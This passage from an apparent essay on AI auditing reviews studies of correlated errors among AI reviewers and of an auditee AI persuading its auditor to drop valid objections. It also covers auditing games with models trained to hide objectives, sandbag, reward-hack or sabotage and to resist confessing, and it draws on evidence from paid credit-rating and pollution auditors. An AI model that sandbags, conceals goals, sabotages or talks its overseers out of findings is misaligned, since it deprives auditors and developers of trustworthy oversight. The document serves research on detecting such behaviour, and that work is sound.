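AI reviewers are cheap enough to use in panels, but their errors overlap heavily. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families on whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the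 time.

More capable models do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The correlation between their errors was 0.56 on a general test and 0.60 on a safety dataset, which made the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges in both cases. On the safety dataset, the models' average accuracy was 71%, and their majority vote was 68% accurate. Using models from different companies hardly helped, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

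A panel of six leading models and five weaker open ones was equivalent to 3.1 independent judges on the safety dataset and was right 71% of the time. But on the general test it was slightly less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so adding variety to a panel helps only if the added models are good enough.

These experiments measured judgements about short texts, not searches for harm. Auditors also would not normally take a majority vote, because one reviewer's flag is reason enough to look again, so the relevant figure is how often every reviewer misses the same harm. Kohli's 51 items suggest that this happens much more often than it would if reviewers erred independently.

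Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the idea to one AI agent that audits another. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that, when both run on the same family of model, 90% of those misses have a shared cause. The second agent then catches 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. They also assume that an internal audit team reports 60% of what its agent catches, so 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed are reported. This figure is calculated from the assumptions, not measured. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the two assumptions, the figure ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%.

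In the same model, an auditing agent from a different company catches about 51% of the faults that the first agent missed. This figure has somewhat more support because it uses a measured result, that nine judges provide about as much information as two independent ones, but nobody has checked whether errors in judging text carry over to auditing. An auditor who uses AI should at least disclose which AI model did the reviewing, so that readers know whether it is related to the one under audit.

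### Auditors who hear an explanation

Most auditors let the auditee comment before reaching a conclusion. Comments can correct mistakes, as OpenAI's explanation of the three-hour delay in its parental alerts may have done, but they can also lead an auditor to drop a sound finding.

Krishnan (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, tested this with AI systems as both actor and auditor. The experiment used 150 borderline cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and the disclosures that accompany a new model. In every case, the acting AI had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the stated policy. The auditing AI gave a private first verdict. In most versions, the acting AI then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

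When the acting AI did not reply, the auditor wrongly cleared none of 25 cases. When the acting AI replied, the auditor switched from objecting to approving in about 12% of cases, although the reply contained no new evidence. In one case, a model had performed poorly for small-business customers. The auditor noticed this at once but accepted the acting AI's proposal to disclose the weakness and address it in later tests. Instructing the auditor to stay independent and not to treat confidence or polish as evidence reduced the rate of these reversals to 4%. The remaining failures all concerned model disclosures.

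Zero errors in 25 cases rules out only error rates above about 11%, so the gap between 0% and 12% is uncertain. Krishnan gives no group sizes for the 12% and 4% figures. If each came from 50 cases, they would represent six errors and two, a difference that chance could easily produce. The article does not name the models it tested. Because it tested models on deliberately borderline cases, its rates do not apply to human auditors or to clear violations. The experiment also does not count how often a reply would have corrected an auditor's mistake.

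Krishnan suggests that an auditor who objects that a requirement lacks evidence should be allowed to approve the case only after receiving that evidence or explaining why the requirement no longer applies. Krishnan concedes that this could be too strict, because a good argument about evidence the auditor has already seen can sometimes justify a change of mind. An auditor would probably lose little by publishing the first verdict alongside the final one, and readers could then judge the change for themselves.

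Background material can also affect an AI auditor before an audit begins. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied Petri, a widely used tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario, the model under test responds, and judge models score the result from 1 to 10. The study examined reward hacking, which in its tests meant using an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible programming task.

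When the researchers gave the auditor a real software project for inspiration, average scores for reward hacking fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairings already scored near the minimum. When the auditor instead received records of the target's behaviour on a related test, scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the related test alone produced most of that rise, so the auditor had apparently learned what kind of cheating to provoke.

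Each average came from about 20 audits. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on two other behaviours, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user who pushes a bad change. The effect of the records on reward hacking disappeared when the behaviour was described differently. Still, the same model could look well or badly behaved depending on what its auditor had read. Comparing two models is therefore fair only if the auditor receives the same material for both, and a developer that supplies the material could influence the result without changing its model.

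### What access adds

Some harms are hard to recognise from a system's answers alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as its code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

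White-box access allows more powerful searches. An auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model most strongly towards a harmful answer, and so find gibberish-like triggers that nobody would think to type. Further training can uncover abilities that the developer tried to remove, since a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. An auditor can also look for signs of a concept inside the model. For example, conversations can reveal cases where a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics, but finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activity would be much better evidence that it doesn't.

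Outside-the-box access helps an auditor decide where to look. An auditor who knows that the developer trained its model on the judgements of an unrepresentative group can test for that group's biases, and can spend less time on risks the developer is known to have tested thoroughly. Casper and colleagues also point to researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

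Developers object that wider access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work at plants, or use an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the model. They argue for access based on what each technique makes possible, but do not estimate how much *s* would rise. Researchers have since tried to measure this by hiding known problems in models and asking auditors to find them.

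### Searching for hidden behaviours

In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its trainers had taught it to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used to train chatbots, and to conceal this. Three teams found the objective.

Success in auditing one model is weak evidence that the same method will work on another. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained an openly available model to have the same objective as the original. Asking the original model to continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour revealed relevant information in 11.4% of attempts. This almost never worked on the copy after it was trained in concealment. The researchers found an internal signal that was active when the copy exploited the flaws, but they did not test whether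 an auditor who did not already know the answer would have understood the signal.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities during tests, and three were harmless, though some of these had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers.

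After 160 hours of work, the auditing team had classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it declared fit for release was a sandbagger. The team had some white-box access, and its measurements of internal activity had pointed to a sandbagger. It did not rely on them because they also reacted to the harmless habits.

The team then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer restored its full performance. The team ran out of time to try this on every model and task, but later analysis suggested that the team could have caught the other sandbagger this way. However, the same training sometimes also improved harmless models, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. With one auditing team and so few models, the exercise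 cannot provide a reliable detection rate.

The largest test so far is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each attempt allowed ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

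| Tools available to the AI investigator | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus results of an automated audit by Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus internal adjustments meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus many varied prompts with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
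| Conversation, plus many varied texts for the model to continue outside any conversation | 58.0% |

The three best sets of tools did not require access to the model's internals, although a user of an ordinary chatbot website cannot use the techniques they rely on. Their advantage came from a helper model that wrote the many prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation.

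White-box tools helped on some of the easier models. One of these expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when users discussed specific laws. The investigator succeeded on this model once in 16 attempts through conversation alone, and eight times when it could also see which concepts were active inside the model. On the models trained most strongly in concealment, white-box tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

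Investigators often had the evidence but misread it. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators interpreted it as flattery and gave the wrong answer. At other times, a misleading tool led them to look for faults that the model did not have.

These results qualify the argument of Casper and colleagues but do not refute it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that a skilled human or a newer system might well outperform. It also could not read the models' training data or train the models, and training was the form of access that helped most in the British exercise. The results do contradict the assumption that an auditor with more access will automatically recognise more.

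An AI auditor can also recognise a harm in one conversation but fail to convey it in the summary. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, along with average scores and an overall report. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

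The automated report and scores revealed only one of the three. The researcher identified all five models correctly, mainly by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The automated auditor had flagged nearly all the relevant conversations, but its overall report omitted them, and the average scores obscured them among many cases of milder misbehaviour. Anyone who relies on AI reviewers should therefore read the worst individual cases as well as the summary.

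The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the test shows only that the audit can catch blatant sabotage. Detecting all three saboteurs is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 37%.

### Estimating *s* with planted defects

The simplest way to estimate *s* is to mix known harms into the material and count how many the reviewer finds. Suppose an auditor adds 50 harmful conversations to the chatbot's logs without telling the reviewer which they are, and the reviewer flags 35. The estimate of *s* is 35/50, or 0.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.82, so the auditor would need between 36,500 and 54,000 random conversations, rather than 42,800. Smaller trials give wider intervals. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours, which is compatible with any rate from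 about 35% to 93%.

The auditor should also plant harmless cases that look suspicious. Without them, a reviewer who flagged everything would score a perfect *s*. AuditBench has this weakness, because its scoring did not penalise the investigator for making nine wrong guesses alongside a right one. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that auditors always publish their detection and false-alarm rates together.

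Real harms may be harder to find than planted ones. Planted harms include only those somebody has thought of, and an invented conversation may stand out from real ones in style. Behaviours planted in models may also be easier to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which training a model for one narrow behaviour changed a small, recognisable part of its internal activity. A behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave no such mark. If the reviewer's *s* were 0.7 for planted harms but 0.35 for real ones, the necessary sample would double to about 85,600 conversations.

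The results could also understate how easily auditors would catch a sandbagging model. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly and did not need to plan it in their written reasoning. A model that did plan it there might be easier to catch.

Past failures are a more realistic test, provided the reviewer has not seen them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested whether AI auditors could find known faults, such as ambiguous instructions, in a scientific benchmark. Five models together identified 83.3% of the faults exactly. But a fault becomes known only after somebody has recognised it, so a test built from known faults also leaves out the hardest cases.

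Auditors can estimate *s* without any known harms by comparing what two reviewers find in the same sample, much as a backcheck compares a first examination with a second. Suppose a sample contains 200 harms and each reviewer finds 140. If their misses are independent, both will find about 98 of the same harms, and 140 × 140/98 correctly gives a total of 200. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will find about 119 of the same harms, and the same calculation gives only 165. Together they will have found 161, so they will think they missed four harms when they actually missed 39.

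Planted cases do not have this problem, because the auditor knows how many there are. They are most informative if they vary in kind and difficulty and the auditor reports *s* separately for each group. Across all tools, AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest-to-audit group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody yet knows which group a real hidden behaviour would resemble.

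## How payment by the developer can change what is reported

When the developer pays for an audit, an auditor who recognises a harm has a reason to leave it out of the report or describe it more mildly, because an unwelcome finding can cost the auditor future income. The developer can also bias the published record without influencing any auditor's judgement, by choosing who does the audit and which results to publish.

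### How a developer can influence an auditor

An auditor who hopes to win next year's contract has a reason not to upset the client. The pressure is greater when there are few clients, because losing one costs the auditor a large share of its income. Credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to default, were in this position before the 2008 financial crisis. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites official figures showing that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business in a sample of securities backed by risky mortgages. Auditors of the most advanced AI systems also have only a handful of potential clients.

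Competition between auditors can favour lenient ones even if none of them changes a finding to please a client. Auditors differ in how strict they are, and a developer that prefers good reports can hire the lenient ones. The strict auditors then lose business and may leave the market.

Many auditors also sell other services. Rating agencies offered issuers paid assessments before the rating, and an AI auditor might sell security work or advice on passing the audit. An adverse finding then puts the income from these services at risk as well as the audit fee, and the auditor may have to criticise a system that its own colleagues helped to design.

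The contract can also limit what an honest auditor reports. If the developer has excluded a product from the scope or may redact certain findings, the auditor can follow the contract and still publish an incomplete report.

An unpaid auditor may still depend on getting access to the developer's next model. Without that access, an evaluation group has less to publish and less to show its funders and staff. METR acknowledged this kind of pressure in its unpaid Hugging Face investigation.

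Finally, an auditor may favour a client without meaning to, by reading ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them both. Bolton and colleagues cite research in which rating agencies often adjusted the results of their statistical models, usually upwards, before settling on a rating. Some of those adjustments may have been deliberate and others unintentional. The threat of punishment does little to prevent unintentional bias, because the auditor does not believe there is anything to expose.

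### When softening a finding pays

A simple model captures the deliberate part of this problem. Suppose an auditor has found a serious harm and could describe it as minor. Let *d* be the added chance of losing the client if the auditor reports the harm in full, and *V* the value of future work for that client. Let *q* be the chance that somebody later exposes the softened finding, and *L* the auditor's loss if that happens. An auditor who cares only about money will soften the finding if

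*d × V > q × L*

Suppose reporting in full would raise an auditor's chance of losing a client worth $5 million by 30 percentage points, while softening the report would carry a 5% chance of exposure, which would lose it $10 million. The expected cost is then $1.5 million for reporting in full and $0.5 million for softening, so the auditor gains $1 million on average by softening the report. The table shows how this gain changes with the auditor's circumstances.

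| Circumstances | Expected cost of reporting in full (*d × V*) | Expected cost of softening (*q × L*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | Soften |
| The client cannot drop the auditor (*d* = 0) | $0 | $0.5 million | Report in full |
| Exposure is more likely (*q* = 0.2) | $1.5 million | $2 million | Report in full |
| *q* = 0.2, but the auditor also expects $3 million of consulting work | $2.4 million | $2 million | Soften |
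| No fee, but future access is worth $2 million to the auditor | $0.6 million | $0.5 million | Soften |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured all four quantities for a real AI audit. But they show that either securing the auditor's appointment or raising the risk of exposure can be enough to make honest reporting more profitable for the auditor. Abolishing the fee may not be enough if the developer still controls access. In the original example, larger penalties alone would work only if the auditor stood to lose more than $30 million.

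The balance also differs between findings. An auditor who leaves out a harm that any customer can reproduce runs a high risk of exposure. The developer also gains little by changing auditors, since any competent replacement would find the same harm. A judgement that the developer's safeguards are too weak is easier to soften, because another expert might honestly disagree. Paid auditors should therefore tend to report blatant harms and soften ambiguous ones. In the first section's hypothetical audit, the auditor recognised 35 harms and reported 28. Those 28 might be all 20 blatant harms and only eight of the 15 ambiguous ones.

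Bolton and colleagues analyse a similar choice for credit ratings. In their model, an agency privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad, and the issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating. Since no issuer would buy a bad rating, the agency earns its fee only by giving a good one. If it gives a good rating to an investment that it knows looks bad, and the investment then defaults, investors ignore its ratings from then on. The agency therefore inflates the rating whenever the fee is larger than the future profits it expects to lose by doing so.

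Suppose the agency's information is right 80% of the time and a quarter of bad investments default. An investment that looks bad has a 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, chance of defaulting. If a default after an inflated rating would lose the agency $10 million in future profits, inflating the rating has an expected cost of $2 million, and the agency will do it for any fee above that. In a boom, when perhaps only a tenth of bad investments default, the expected cost falls to $0.8 million. Bolton and colleagues conclude that inflation is most likely in booms, when defaults are rarer and more investors take ratings at face value. They also find that agencies are more inclined to inflate ratings for large or repeat clients.

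In their model, Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell, after a default, whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, an assumption they call somewhat extreme. It would be even more extreme for most AI audits, because an outsider would need the auditor's working notes to find out what the auditor knew.

### Honest auditors and selective publication

A developer that chooses which audit reports to publish can bias the published record even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors examine the same system, and each has an independent 70% chance of finding a certain harm. If the developer must publish all three reports, at least one will include the harm 97% of the time. If the developer may publish only the most favourable report, that report will include the harm only when all three auditors find it, which happens 34% of the time. A single auditor whose report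 had to be published would reveal the harm more often, 70% of the time.

The same thing happens with scores. If honest auditors' scores for a system vary around the correct value with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of three scores will be about 8.5 points too high on average, and the highest of five about 11.6. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of three would be about 1.7 points too high. A developer therefore gains most from shopping for opinions when auditors disagree widely.

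In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this effect to explain why credit ratings became more inflated in the years before the financial crisis, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. In their model, agencies give unbiased forecasts, but issuers choose which ones to publish. Agencies tend to agree about simple assets, so issuers gain little by choosing among their forecasts. As assets became more complex, forecasts diverged and the most favourable one became more misleading. AI auditing is closer to rating complex assets, because its methods are new and auditors seldom examine the same material in the same way.

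Readers can correct for shopping if they know how many opinions the developer obtained, for example by subtracting 8.5 points from the best of three scores. But AI audit contracts are usually confidential, so readers often can't do this. Investors who relied on credit ratings had the same problem. Bolton and colleagues quote a former president of Moody's, one of the three largest rating agencies, who acknowledged that there was a lot of shopping and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

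A second credit rating agency can leave investors worse off. It adds information if issuers publish both ratings, but it also gives issuers another chance to obtain a good one. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, two competing agencies often produce a less efficient market than a single agency. Requiring issuers to pay in advance, whatever the rating, would remove the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers could still withhold the ones they disliked.

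A developer gains less from shopping for a favourable audit when auditors tend to miss the same harms. In the previous section's example, two reviewers each miss 30% of harms, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. If the developer could publish only the more favourable report, a harm would be reported about 60% of the time, compared with 49% if the misses were independent. Auditors whose errors are independent are therefore valuable when readers see all their reports, but they also give a developer a better chance of getting a favourable report if it can choose which one to publish.

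Who orders an opinion may also affect how carefully the expert works. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model (*Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, 2016), ratings contain larger errors when the issuer orders them than when investors do. However, investors in the model order ratings too often, so neither arrangement is always better for society.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

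Credit ratings offer a natural test of these ideas because the payer changed. Investors paid Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) for ratings until 1970, when Moody's began charging issuers. S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, often for ratings of the same bonds.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. This rise lowered the interest rate that issuers paid by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

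Because the rise was measured against Moody's ratings, a general change in the bond market is unlikely to have caused it. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Both patterns fit the incentive model. Still, a fifth of a category is a modest change, and higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate.

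*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same change more favourably. After the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid agencies' ratings. When issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic about a company, its future profits tended to be higher. The paper suggests that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more confidential information. If so, S&P's ratings may have risen partly because it had learned good news about its clients.

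The two interpretations are compatible, since a paying client may give an auditor both better information and a reason to be lenient. In an AI audit, the better information could have a larger effect than the leniency. Suppose a system has 100 harms, and an unpaid outsider covers 30% of them, recognises 70% of those and reports every harm recognised. The outsider would report 21 harms. A paid auditor with twice the coverage and the same recognition rate, who reports only 80% of the harms recognised, would report about 34. The outsider's audit would still be better if the harms the paid auditor left out included the most serious ones.

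Later studies tested whether ratings are more generous when an agency has more to lose. A study in Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies* compared S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was more likely to give the higher of the two ratings if a company had more short-term debt, had a new chief executive or finance chief, or had used S&P for a smaller share of its bonds. Companies with short-term debt have to borrow again soon, which raises the value of future work (*V*). Companies that have new managers or already use other agencies are probably more likely to leave S&P (a higher *d*). Egan-Jones has an interest in publicising this result, but the pattern fits the model's predictions.

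Research summarized in the Review of Finance found that credit rating agencies also gave the most optimistic ratings to whichever type of asset earned them the most. In 2005 they earned about 2.5 times as much from structured products, such as bundles of mortgages, as from corporate bonds. By 2009 they earned more from corporate bonds.

Having investors pay does not guarantee better ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither way of paying led to stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Because the comparison included only one investor-paid agency, it is hard to separate the effect of payment from that agency's skill and resources. Investors can also want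 biased ratings. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an experiment in which their client investor's position biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company's investors were more sophisticated.

Egan-Jones may have been most useful as a check on S&P. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes were more informative. In the incentive model, a second published opinion raises *q* because anyone can see when the two agencies disagree. An outside evaluator could have the same effect on a developer-paid AI audit without replacing the auditor, if both examined the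 same system and published their results.

Unlike an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, none of these studies assigned the payer at random. Agencies chose when to change their business model and which companies to cover, so other differences may explain part of the results.

### Whether competition makes ratings better

Politicians and regulators have often called for more competition between rating agencies. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to test how S&P and Moody's responded to Fitch's competition.

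As Fitch's share grew, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with S&P's lower, "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely in one analysis to default within three years as those with its safer, "investment" grades. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

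Becker and Milbourn considered several other explanations. Defaults might have been harder to predict in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, but companies' accounts predicted default just as well there. Those industries might also have been booming, but Fitch's share was unrelated to profits or demand for debt. They also used Fitch's 1995 market share to predict its later growth, since it tended to grow faster where it had started small. Later events in an industry could not have affected that prediction.

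S&P and Moody's continued to rate more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so issuers were not simply replacing them. A likelier explanation is that competition reduced the profits the two agencies could expect from a good reputation, which lowered their loss from exposure (*L*) in the incentive model. Issuers may also have gained bargaining power because they had another agency to turn to.

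The result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's growth and found no relationship between its market share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. *Information effect of entry into credit ratings* provides a counterexample from the insurance market. When S&P began rating insurers, which A.M. Best had long done, it set higher standards than A.M. Best for a similar rating. The insurers that chose a second rating from S&P were better than average for their A.M. Best category, and they apparently did so to show that they were safer than their rivals.

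Competition can reward strictness if customers know which auditors are strict and care about the difference. A developer with a safe system could then gain by hiring a strict auditor. If customers only ask whether a system has a certificate, the same developer would pay more for the strict audit and gain nothing from it.

### When reputation keeps a paid auditor honest

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer-paid credit ratings give investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the conflict of interest. Even among the mortgage products at the centre of the financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is evidence that the agencies could rank products by risk, but it does not show that the ratings were at the right level, because raising every rating by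 two categories would leave the ranking unchanged. Someone deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release needs its rating to be at the right level, although a ranking might be enough for choosing between two systems.

Reputation, legal liability and professional standards can all keep a paid auditor honest. In the incentive model, reputation and liability raise *L*, because an auditor who is caught loses other clients or has to pay damages. Professional standards can oblige auditors to keep evidence, which raises *q*, and specify which findings they must report, which leaves the developer less to gain by switching auditors. Many auditors also want to do honest work and would turn down the extra $1 million in the original example.

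Reputation and liability deter incomplete reporting only if somebody discovers the harm, connects it to the audit and shows that the auditor should have reported it. The chance of exposure, *q*, is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, *q* is 0.05, as in the original example. Doubling the last two, perhaps by publishing the audit's exact scope and preserving the auditor's notes, would raise *q* to 0.2 and make full reporting the cheaper choice.

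Delay weakens the deterrent. If the auditor discounts future losses by 10% a year, losing $10 million in ten years is like losing about $3.9 million now. Even with *q* at 0.2, softening would have an expected cost of only about $0.8 million, compared with $1.5 million for reporting in full. Becker and Milbourn say that investors learn slowly how accurate a bond rating agency is, because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating.

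The penalty also has to be large enough. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Scholl points out that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000. Even a certain fine of that size would not outweigh an expected loss of $1.5 million. The penalty can be far larger, as when Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its clients and collapsed. But Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. S&P and Moody's eventually settled with the US government over inflated mortgage ratings, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts, but both survived.

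Bolton and colleagues describe a model by other economists in which a rating agency builds a reputation by rating accurately, then exploits it by selling inflated ratings. The agency has more reason to do this as complex products bring in more of its income. An AI auditor's honest early reports are therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave once its contracts are much larger.

AI audits meet these conditions only in part. Some harms are quick and easy to detect. If an auditor certifies that a chatbot refuses requests for sexual deepfakes, a journalist can test the claim the same day. Other harms develop over months, occur in one conversation in a million, or affect only a company's internal systems. Even when such a harm becomes public, the developer may have changed the model since the audit, and the auditor can say that the harm was out of scope or arose after the audit. Many auditors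 are also young organisations with few assets, so anyone who sued them could recover little. They have no settled professional standards like those in accounting.

Customers may not demand strict audits if other people would bear most of the harm. Scholl expects some buyers of AI to prefer an auditor with minimal requirements, so that developers can concentrate on new features. This is one objection to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to assess AI systems. Scholl argues that developers would choose among IVOs by speed and cost, much as banks chose among rating agencies. An insurer that had to pay for the harm would have more reason to insist on a strict auditor, but only for harms its policy covered.

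Paying auditors for each harm they find would not necessarily solve the problem. *Both eyes open* (Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which AI companies can see how good their auditor is before deciding how safely to behave. Good auditors deter unsafe behaviour, so they find little of it. If they are paid mainly for catching violations, they cannot recover the cost of better tools and staff. The paper instead proposes paying auditors by default and withholding the money if the government finds that they missed something they should have detected. This would work only if the government could discover such misses, which the model assumes.

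*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and radio devices. Public bodies did more of the work where risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, and a company's claims were costly to verify or involved sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved throughout, while for radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision. The comparison does not show which arrangement misses fewer harms.

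Stein and colleagues conclude that private auditors under public oversight can handle AI companies' governance, security and black-box tests, but that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests that need deeper access. The incentive model supports a similar division. An auditor who softens the results of a black-box test risks exposure, because outsiders can often repeat the test. Few people could repeat a test that used a model's internal workings or confidential records, so softened results would be much harder to detect and the auditor's reputation would offer less protection.

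## Field evidence on auditors chosen and paid by those they audit

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat could randomly choose which factories kept selecting and paying their own pollution auditors, an advantage over researchers who studied credit ratings. Evidence from Italian towns and from factories that supply multinational brands helps separate the effect of selecting the auditor from the effect of paying.

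### The experiment in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory pollution audits in 1996. Every year, a plant with high pollution potential hires an audit firm, which visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes apparently strict rules, under which a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

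Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and some audits reportedly sold for as little as 10,000. Taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back on audits and moved into consulting because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

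The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed such an audit. Most were textile factories. In 2009 and 2010, a control group of 240 plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other 233, the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per plant (about $900) from a central fund. They also sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These backchecks were unannounced and typically took place 10 days after the auditor's visit.

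In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they calculated

*(auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings*

and averaged the results into one score per auditor. If the auditor reported 100 where the backcheck found 180, and the standard deviation was 80, the score for that pollutant would be −1. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. One weakness of this formula is that overstating one pollutant could offset understating another.

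To compare accuracy in the two groups, the researchers also had the colleges backcheck some control plants near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors that this might happen. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution again at 408 of the 473 plants.

### What auditors reported and what backchecks found

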